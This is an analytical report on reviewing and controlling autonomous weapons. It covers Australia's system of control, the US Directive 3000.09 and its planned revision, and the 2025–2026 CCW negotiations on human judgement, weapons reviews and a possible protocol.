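To answer the question about responsibility, the ministry would have to decide in advance who is responsible for each part of this process. The manufacturer could be responsible for the measured error rate, the ministry for the one-in-ten limit, an intelligence officer for the traffic count and the commander for the decision to launch. If the munition then hit an ambulance, investigators would at least know whose work to examine first.

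### Australia's system of control

In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described another way to combine reviews with human control, which it called a "system of control". Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explains the idea using the example of a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires, the government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked its performance, lawyers have confirmed that it meets legal standards, and instructors have taught the soldier to use it. Orders then limit when the soldier may shoot. On this view, people control an autonomous weapon through a similar series of decisions.

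The system has nine stages, starting with the government's strategic priorities. They include an evaluation after each action, which feeds back into the other stages. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) lists stages in between, including design, testing and review, training and certification, limits on the weapon's use, and further certification and training before deployment.

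None of these stages requires a person to make a decision at the moment of the strike. Sanders explains that a weapon could in principle carry out lethal strikes lawfully without human intervention after deployment, if people had designed it and limited its use properly. If the weapon could not make an assessment the law requires, such as whether a strike is proportionate, an earlier control would prevent its use where that assessment is needed.

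The Australian account explains better than the 2017 proposal how a reviewer's conditions reach the battlefield. The limit of ten civilian vehicles would be included in the crews' training, and then in the rules of engagement and targeting directives, which govern what a force may attack and when. After each attack, evaluators would compare the actual traffic with the forecast.

However, the account does not establish what the limit should be. Sanders finds that someone still has to set the standards, such as how reliably software must recognise its targets and whether it must abort a strike when other objects come within the warhead's radius. Governments also have to decide which rules of war depend too much on context for a machine to apply. The 2017 questions would be useful here, although they do not specify the numbers either.

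Sanders also warns that the system largely describes what a modern military already does, which makes it easy to adopt but means that a military could do so without changing anything. Another danger is that responsibility spreads across so many stages that people at each one assume someone else has checked the law.

In 2024 Sanders noted that Australia had not yet published its principles for responsible military AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) now requires AI use to be lawful and to follow "values-based principles". These requirements are sensible but too general to determine how many civilian vehicles a munition may examine.

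The organisation Article 36 wants human control over individual attacks. Whether the Australian system would satisfy it depends on who sets the limits on a weapon's use, and when. If a commander sets them for each attack after looking at the area, the two approaches are similar. If a headquarters sets them once for a whole campaign, nobody may notice that the area is crowded with civilians on a market day.

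### Reviews that continue after fielding

Reviewers can answer some questions about control only after an army has used the weapon. They can check during design whether the munition has a radio link, and before fielding whether the manual explains the limit of ten vehicles, but they cannot know at either stage whether commanders will estimate traffic accurately.

Suppose footage from the first 50 searches shows that the munitions examined an average of 25 civilian vehicles per search instead of ten. The expected number of mistaken strikes would be about 12 instead of five. A rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not require one here, because no one has modified the munition. Reviewers who routinely examined the footage could require better surveillance before launch or shorten the permitted search.

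Continuing reviews also suit the way armed forces buy AI better than a single review before purchase does. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja compare some of these purchases to buying a service rather than goods, because the supplier has to keep changing the product to maintain or improve it.

It is less clear where the reviewers' work should end. Government experts, academics and industry representatives discussed this in Sydney in 2023, at the first of Australia's expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. They drew up 30 elements of possible good practice, but Sanders and Cavdarski report that the boundary between a weapons review and legal advice during operations remained a key challenge. In the munition example, the reviewers could reasonably be responsible for the limit of ten vehicles, and the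 commander's legal adviser for checking whether each attack meets it. The adviser would also have to tell the reviewers when the limit proved unworkable, so that they didn't keep approving weapons on the same mistaken assumption.

### Lessons from medicines, pesticides and nuclear power

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and the organisation Article 36 looked to other fields for improvements, studying European Union and British rules on nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and police use of less-lethal weapons. Regulators in these fields must also handle uncertain risks to human health while keeping their rules workable.

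The organisation Article 36 reported the initial findings in 2016. The findings suggested that states should review weapons in several phases, use experts from several disciplines, carefully assess effects on health and consider publishing some results or procedures. Independent bodies would help enforce compliance, and new evidence of harm would trigger a further review. It would also be clear which politicians were accountable for the outcome.

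Some states already do part of this. For instance, British lawyers review a weapon in phases, and Belgium's commission includes a doctor. The automatic review after harm would probably be the most valuable addition for autonomous weapons, because testing cannot cover every place where an army might use them. A ministry could suspend its approval of the munition after a second confirmed strike on a civilian vehicle, and restore it only once reviewers had found the cause.

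The comparison with medicines also shows how difficult that would be. Patients and doctors can report a drug's side effects to the regulator and have good reason to do so. A munition's victims may live in enemy territory, where the army that launched it has no investigators and has some reason not to look for harm. The trigger would therefore work only if reviewers also accepted evidence from outsiders, such as aid organisations and journalists.

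Independence is also harder to copy, because a medicines regulator usually judges a private company's product, while weapons reviewers judge something their own government wants. Sweden's delegation comes fairly close to an independent regulator, but it cannot forbid a purchase. Political accountability may be easier to arrange. The one-in-ten limit is a choice about acceptable risk rather than a technical finding, so a minister should approve and answer for it.

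### Self-judgement and secrecy

Two states could answer all the 2017 questions about the same munition, set very different limits, and both maintain that their commanders had sufficient control. A state that accepted a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken strike would allow a 20-minute search of the smaller square, while one that accepted an even chance would allow a search of just over four hours.

More detailed international guidance would narrow the difference, but the organisation Article 36 kept its framework flexible to suit future technologies. States might at least agree that reviewers must estimate how many civilian vehicles a weapon will examine, even if they could not agree on the acceptable risk. They would then be disagreeing about a number, which is easier to discuss than the meaning of "sufficient".

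Each state would also still judge its own weapons. Goussac and Liivoja recall that during the drafting of Additional Protocol I, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but it did not win widespread support. The 2017 proposal does not revive that idea. It also relies on states having reviewers, and few are known to have them. The organisation Article 36 expects that an international obligation would encourage more states to do reviews, which is plausible, although the Protocol has not had that effect on most of its parties.

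Secrecy could become slightly less of a problem. Publishing the munition's error rate would help an enemy, but a state could publish the one-in-ten limit and its method of calculation, because the limit applies to any weapon and reveals nothing about this one. Other governments could then compare the state's standards with their own, though they would still have to trust that its reviewers had used honest figures.

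### From the review to the battlefield

A review ends before most attacks begin, so its conditions affect a commander only if somebody turns them into orders, training or features of the weapon. Orders are quick to issue, but a general under pressure can relax them just as quickly. Engineers could make the 20-minute limit much harder to ignore by building it into the munition, but the munition would then search for the full 20 minutes even on market day, unless the commander chose a shorter time.

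More flexible technical controls may be possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems and attaching legal rules that software evaluates while the systems operate. It lists a military mission plan among the documents that could work this way. A launcher built this way could block firing if the search area was too large, the footage of the road was too old or more than ten civilian vehicles were expected.

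Such a launcher would catch honest mistakes and leave a record for investigators. But it would depend on the figures people entered, so a commander who wanted to launch could understate the traffic. It also could not decide whether destroying a particular tank justified the danger to the people living beside the road.

Training therefore has to cover both a condition and the reasons for it. For example, commanders need to know that the 20-minute rule is based on an assumption of ten civilian vehicles. Otherwise, they have no reason to shorten the search on market day, when that assumption no longer holds.

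## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, but it has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets a standard of human judgment and a procedure for approving weapons, and the department's lawyers review the same weapons separately. This is close to the combination that the organisation Article 36 proposed in 2017, except that no treaty requires it. The directive's latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

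As Lawfare explains, the directive determines which weapons need extra scrutiny before anyone may develop them, but it neither permits nor prohibits any specific type of weapon. People have often misread it as a ban. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many colleagues thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

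### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive uses the broad definition of an autonomous weapon, under which a weapon counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, suggest them to the operator and guide itself to the one the operator chooses.

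The 2012 text did not define "specific target group", but the new version does. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, annotated the new version in *Noteworthy* and considered this definition its most significant clarification. Under the definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The munition from the earlier examples is therefore autonomous, since it attacks any military vehicle it finds.

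A weapon's category can also depend on how crews use it. Some homing munitions find their target only after launch, and the directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view when the seeker switches on. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a surveillance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

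The classification matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval, even if they are meant to kill people. The physicist Gubrud (2015) complained that the original directive gave such weapons a green light. That somewhat exaggerates how permissive the current text is, since it still requires testing and a legal review. But a programme manager who can present a weapon as semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

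### Why nobody has to approve each strike

The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that people exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they do not control it manually. For example, a captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic because missiles are approaching has made that decision.

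In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy.

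The standard has no stated minimum, and Tan reports that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague. Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. The limit on area was new in 2023, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could intend a search lasting a week across a whole province.

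A munition that searches for six hours without a radio link might meet the directive's standard of human judgment but still fail to comply with the directive if it uses AI. The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which require the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. No person could deactivate the munition without a radio link. The manufacturer might reply that the munition can disarm itself, and the principle does not require a person to do it.

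### The senior review

Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff advises the officials but makes no decisions.

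At the development stage, the officials mostly assess the design and the plans. For the vehicle-hunting munition, they would verify that the launch procedure allows a commander to exercise judgment, that the search ends as intended, and that the design and planned use account for the risk to civilian vehicles. They would also check the testing plans.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials need evidence that it has been tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it, and that crews have shown they can use it with appropriate care. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

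The directive contains no figure for acceptable risk, but it assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave.

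A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. An update that helps the munition recognise tanks covered in tyres would need testing, but perhaps not another senior review. Moving an unmodified munition from the front to a highway might not trigger this rule. However, commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval, and the monitoring is supposed to detect a change of surroundings. These requirements address a change of place better than a rule about modifications alone.

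### The separate legal review

The department's lawyers review every intended purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding, both coordinated with the department's general counsel.

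The three officials only verify that the lawyers have completed the review. Its result matters because another paragraph allows the services to support only weapons that are consistent with the law. The officials then have to make further checks, so they could reject a lawful weapon because its controls are confusing or its crews poorly trained. The organisation Article 36 wanted legal reviewers to examine human control, whereas the American procedure has senior officials with wider responsibilities examine human judgment. These officials may know more than a lawyer about how troops will use the weapon in practice, but they also have more reason to want the weapon.

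### Exemptions and waivers

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, or mines. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber systems (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

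Some autonomous weapons fall under the directive but do not need senior approval, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The table shows how the rules apply to weapons like those discussed earlier.

| Weapon | Treatment under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode against missiles | Supervised defence against objects | No |
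| Munition that searches for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Munition that searches for any military vehicle | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Sea mine that attacks passing submarines | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that only suggests targets to people | Probably outside, as it is not a weapon system | No |

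Most of these results are sensible, since the two searching munitions leave more to the machine than the gun or the drone does. The mine is the exception, because it leaves people the least control. The last row matters most for current wars, because an officer may approve hundreds of names from software that never went through this procedure.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. Scharre calls this an "escape clause". Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request the waiver jointly, but since 2023 any one of four can request it. The waiver removes only the need for senior approval, not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. However, when the senior review is waived, the senior officials do not have to check that those duties have been fulfilled.

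### How often officials have used the procedure

Almost nothing is public about how the directive's senior review has been used. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the review, seven years after the directive created it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed, or was developing, lethal autonomous weapons.

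This record may mean that the services built only exempt weapons, or that they avoided a procedure they found confusing. The original directive did not explain where to send a request, and Scharre notes that nothing in the purchasing process prompted staff to ask whether a weapon needed review. The 2023 version added a flow chart, the working group and a duty to document every decision that a weapon is exempt. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these changes made the review usable without imposing major new limits. Officials may have approved weapons since then without announcing it, so the directive's text doesn't support Tan's conclusion that the armed forces do not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

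Congress should receive more information than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence committees must receive a report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A later law, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, adds legal reviews to those reports. It also requires the secretary to notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notification must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. No count of approvals, refusals or waivers appears to be public.

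### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives few details about the changes. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews or more exemptions. But it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than the current standard of judgment and would be hard to meet with a munition that has no radio link.

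No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may be late, or it may have issued a version without publishing it. The law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so members of Congress should find out before the public does.

Outside experts have suggested several changes. Tan wants the department to clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This broader definition would close the largest gap in the table above, but it might send the three officials far more cases than they could examine properly.

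A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could add to their work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that its planners want purchasing powers from Congress. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers. The reported plans do not mention the senior review. The current directive would cover the command because it applies throughout the department, but a command created to field drones quickly will probably want more exemptions and waivers.

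### The Senate committee's draft

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on a draft defence bill that would put the senior review into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but is more detailed than the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to supply enough data for monitoring. The department would keep records of the data and logic behind the weapon's choice of targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

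These provisions would move the American standard much closer to human control. Read strictly, they would rule out the six-hour munition, which nobody can supervise or stop. They would go further than the organisation Article 36, which does not require a way to recall every weapon. The repository would also help reviewers learn from mistakes that no test had revealed.

The draft nevertheless urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

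Republicans on the committee had accepted the provisions, which largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. NOTUS reported in June that the defence bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. To become law, it would have to pass the Senate, survive negotiations with the House of Representatives and get the president's signature.

### What one government can change alone

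The directive is good evidence that a state can adopt both weapons reviews and a standard of human judgment without waiting for a treaty, and any other government could copy it. It is also more detailed than a treaty is likely to be, since it names the officials who must approve a weapon and specifies what the weapon's controls must show the operator.

The United States can also rewrite these rules on its own. Under the 2012 text, a supervised defensive weapon avoided senior review only if it was in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition. It also exempted supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, without the limit to urgent or mass attacks that it set for weapons defending bases and crewed ships. These may be reasonable choices for a navy that wants unmanned ships, but other states had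 no say in them. The deputy secretary of defense signed the new version, and whoever holds that office can also waive the senior review.

The Pentagon can strengthen the directive when it revises it on its own, as it did in 2023 by adding the limit on area, the check on risks to civilians and other non-targets, and the new review after major changes. A statute would make such gains harder to reverse. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because the armed forces want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should write the human role into law.

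Even a statute would give other countries no right to complain if the United States broke its own rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the June order makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI. An American law also could not restrict anyone else's weapons. This weakens it at home too, because American officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if their competitors do.

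## What the United Nations talks have agreed on reviews and on control

A national directive binds only the country that issued it, and states have done most of their work on common rules under the CCW. Its parties decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the GGE later took over. Three of the group's texts show how far states have moved: the guiding principles of 2019, a draft of December 2025 and the report of September 2026. None of them is legally binding.

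### The principles of 2019

The GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Principle E closely follows Article 36 and requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, but only in accordance with their own obligations. The United States and Turkey could therefore accept the principle without taking on the Article 36 duty, which is in a protocol they had never joined.

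Another principle keeps people responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The group had already agreed on this in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. This principle is much weaker than a duty of meaningful human control, because an army could launch a munition that nobody can supervise or recall and still name the officer who answers for the result. Other principles mention human-machine interaction and a responsible chain of command, but they don't specify how much a person must know or be able to do.

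Human control was missing partly because Russia and the United States objected to references to it, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Reviews were easier to include because most states had already accepted them in a treaty.

### The draft of December 2025

In 2023 the parties instructed the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" and kept revising it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, contains wording that the group had provisionally accepted, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

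The bans in this draft add little to existing law. They would bar a state from using autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, or whose effects the state cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The draft does not ban weapons that target people.

The part on control is more original. Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. This wording makes control a means of obeying the law rather than a separate duty. States "should" then ensure such control through several measures:

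- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a safeguard against the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
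- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

The second measure closely resembles the limits that the ICRC and the organisation Article 36 recommend. Given the objections of 2019, the group made progress by accepting it even provisionally. But the draft contains no figures, and deactivation by a person is only one of several options. The munition from the earlier examples, which searches for six hours without a radio link, could comply if it destroyed itself at the end. Taken literally, the last measure would protect soldiers on foot, because they are not objects, but the drafters may have meant "military objectives", the usual legal term.

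The clause on reviews also uses "should". States should review new autonomous weapons "in addition to their legal obligations", and should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The draft also encourages them to share their review practices voluntarily.

The draft covers reviews and control in separate parts and would not require reviewers to check a weapon against the list of measures. The closest thing to a link is a clause requiring states to take the bans and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons. A government that followed this clause would have good reason to ask its reviewers about control, as the organisation Article 36 proposed in 2017.

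Support for negotiating from the rolling text grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries in September 2025, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states had taken that position. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, just over half of all CCW parties.

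### From "should" to "must"

The GGE's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UN software transcribed the meetings, and the transcripts, though not official records, show how the wording changed. On 3 September, the chair circulated a revised report. According to a transcript of that morning's meeting (United Nations, 2026), he said he had changed the paragraph on reviews to reflect states' differing obligations. Under the new wording, states "must" conduct reviews, but in accordance with their own obligations under applicable international law.

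That afternoon, the United States proposed deleting "must", according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. Turkey objected to the list of stages from study to adoption because it came from a protocol Turkey had not joined, and wanted the chair to restore the qualifier "as appropriate". Both the list and "must" had been in principle E since 2019. The main difference was that the words might now end up in a treaty, which is probably what worried Turkey.

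Ukraine had answered this kind of objection earlier in the session. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, its delegate pointed out that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective reviews while some parties have none, and described reviews as an emerging standard of international law. The observation is correct, but it doesn't establish a legal duty, because the states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews do so as a matter of policy. The British delegate saw more value in the sentence encouraging states to exchange practices, which could build confidence in each other's standards.

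By Friday afternoon, "should" had become "must" in paragraph 37, on legal reviews. Turkey's delegate listed it among the paragraphs "expressed as must" in a statement that the United Nations transcribed a few hours before the group adopted the report. Delegates still had an evening of work ahead, so the statement is strong but not conclusive evidence of the adopted wording.

The September clause probably covers less than the December one, although its verb sounds stricter. The December draft encouraged every state to do reviews in addition to whatever the law already required of it. The September wording ties the duty to each state's existing obligations. Parties to the Protocol must do what Article 36 already requires, and a state that recognises no obligation to do reviews can conclude that the clause requires nothing of it.

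Turkey put this reading on record. Its delegate said that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, and that by accepting the word "must" Turkey did not acknowledge a rule of customary law. Turkey also denied that the references to control create new legal standards, and said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The chair agreed to include the statement in the record. The statement does not change the text for other states, but they could cite it to support the same narrow reading of the report.

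The duty to review modifications was even more controversial. On Thursday the United States said it could not accept the clause, which Ukraine had defended as a safeguard against misuse. Britain wanted it to cover any "material" change, a term reviewers already know. Brazil recalled an earlier American suggestion to refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. This test would be useful because it depends on how a modification affects the weapon's legality.

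### The new definition

EJIL: Talk! reproduces the definition in paragraph 25 of the adopted report. A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

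The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated combination", and the change may bring in more parts of a network. The reference to loss of life is also new in the main sentence. States had disagreed about the word "lethal" for some time, and Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, covered the dispute at the September 2025 session. The December draft dealt with the issue in a separate paragraph, under which a weapon still counted even if it could also be used without killing anyone.

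The chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A munition built to destroy lorries is therefore covered if it can kill the driver. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. An observer from the University of Nottingham had complained on Thursday that an earlier version gave deaths priority over injuries and damage to objects, although IHL protects civilians and their property from all of these. The complaint is fair in principle, but almost any weapon that can destroy a vehicle can also kill someone.

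The definition also leaves out systems that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. According to the chair, a particular formation the attackers have identified is such a group, but a category of targets is not, because the system then decides which objects in it to strike. The American directive makes the same distinction, so the vehicle-hunting munition is autonomous under both definitions.

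Turkey called the definition descriptive and open to revision. It still gives states an agreed starting point, which they had lacked for a decade, and it is broad enough that governments would find it hard to claim they have no such weapons.

### What disappeared in the last two days

The chair himself made one of the largest cuts, removing a clause in the December draft under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. On Thursday he told delegates that he had removed it because some of them would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and replacing it with "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil, Germany and several other states regretted the removal. Germany said it still considered the subject an integral part of any future negotiations.

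The removal matters especially for weapons reviews because the remaining bans cover only the use of unlawful weapons. States bound by Article 36 must still review a new weapon during development, but the removed clause would have made clear that they could not build it if it failed the review.

Predictability and reliability were newer to the text. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that participants in a January consultation had noticed that the December draft did not mention them. The group later added both terms, along with traceability and explainability. The British delegate defined traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output. Thursday's version no longer included explainability but kept the other three terms.

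The United States said on Thursday that it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph but was willing to work on the wording. Israel supported deletion and was especially concerned about "traceable" because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Turkey asked only for a qualifier such as "sufficiently", since nobody can guarantee that a learning system will be perfectly predictable. Pakistan replied that it did not want absolute predictability either, but could not see how to hold anyone accountable without traceability. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL if it could not predict the effects of its weapons.

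Turkey's objection was reasonable, and a qualifier would have answered it. The complaint about undefined terms is weaker, because the group could have defined them, as the Nottingham observer proposed. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report contains none of the four terms. A United Nations transcript shows that the chair later told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the report does require people to be able to understand the weapons' use and expected effects. This requirement preserves part of the idea, but reviewers lose the more specific qualities that engineers can test.

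Human Rights Watch also found that the final text no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of the weapons. If the text dropped the clause on design and development entirely, it also lost its closest link between reviews and human control.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now refers to international humanitarian law (IHL) where it had referred to international law. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate had defended the wider term during the session because human rights law also applies in war. The chair's summary at the preparatory meeting used "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is narrower than "international law" but broader than IHL, so the narrowing may be less complete than Human Rights Watch suggests.

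A smaller change was to the word order of the central phrase. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but Turkey's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment". The Nottingham observer had warned that the word "human" no longer stood before "control" in two paragraphs. With the new word order, a government could argue that an automatic safeguard counts as control. Stop Killer Robots, however, thought Thursday's version still treated control as something people exercise.

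| Subject | Principles of 2019 | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons reviews | "Must", within each state's obligations | "Should", in addition to each state's obligations | "Must", within each state's obligations (as of the last afternoon) |
| Role of people | Human responsibility | Human judgement and control "is needed" | Control and human judgement |
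| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | No rule | "Shall refrain" | No rule |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Added during 2026, then deleted |

It is harder to establish who was responsible for each deletion. The transcripts show that the United States and Israel asked to remove the subparagraph on predictability, and that Russia asked the chair to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used". Norway, Switzerland and others opposed Russia's change because they wanted a clear separation between bans and restrictions. The next day Turkey listed that paragraph among those using "must", so Russia's wording had probably prevailed. Russia also proposed adding language from 2019 on the risks of civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists.

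Delegates discussed the paragraphs on control in informal sessions, so outsiders depend on diplomats and campaigners for accounts of the other changes. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those responsible. Two diplomatic sources told Reuters that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations.

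Le Poidevin also reports that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and that the United States formally asked at least six countries to support its view of the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that the United States still wanted a consensus. Both the United States and Russia could have blocked the report, but neither did.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

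The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse its set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The governments that had accepted this report then disagreed about what to do next. At the preparatory meeting, Austria argued that more discussion would settle nothing and that the parties should start negotiating a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Russia called human control an important way to ensure compliance with IHL, but would let each state choose its form. Britain and China supported a new mandate without insisting on a treaty.

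The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day, according to Løvold. During the week, a clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though being open to negotiations commits a government to very little.

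Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the majority made concessions during the final night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force still undecided. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

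The GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any state can still stop the parties from choosing a protocol, even if the group's text would work as one.

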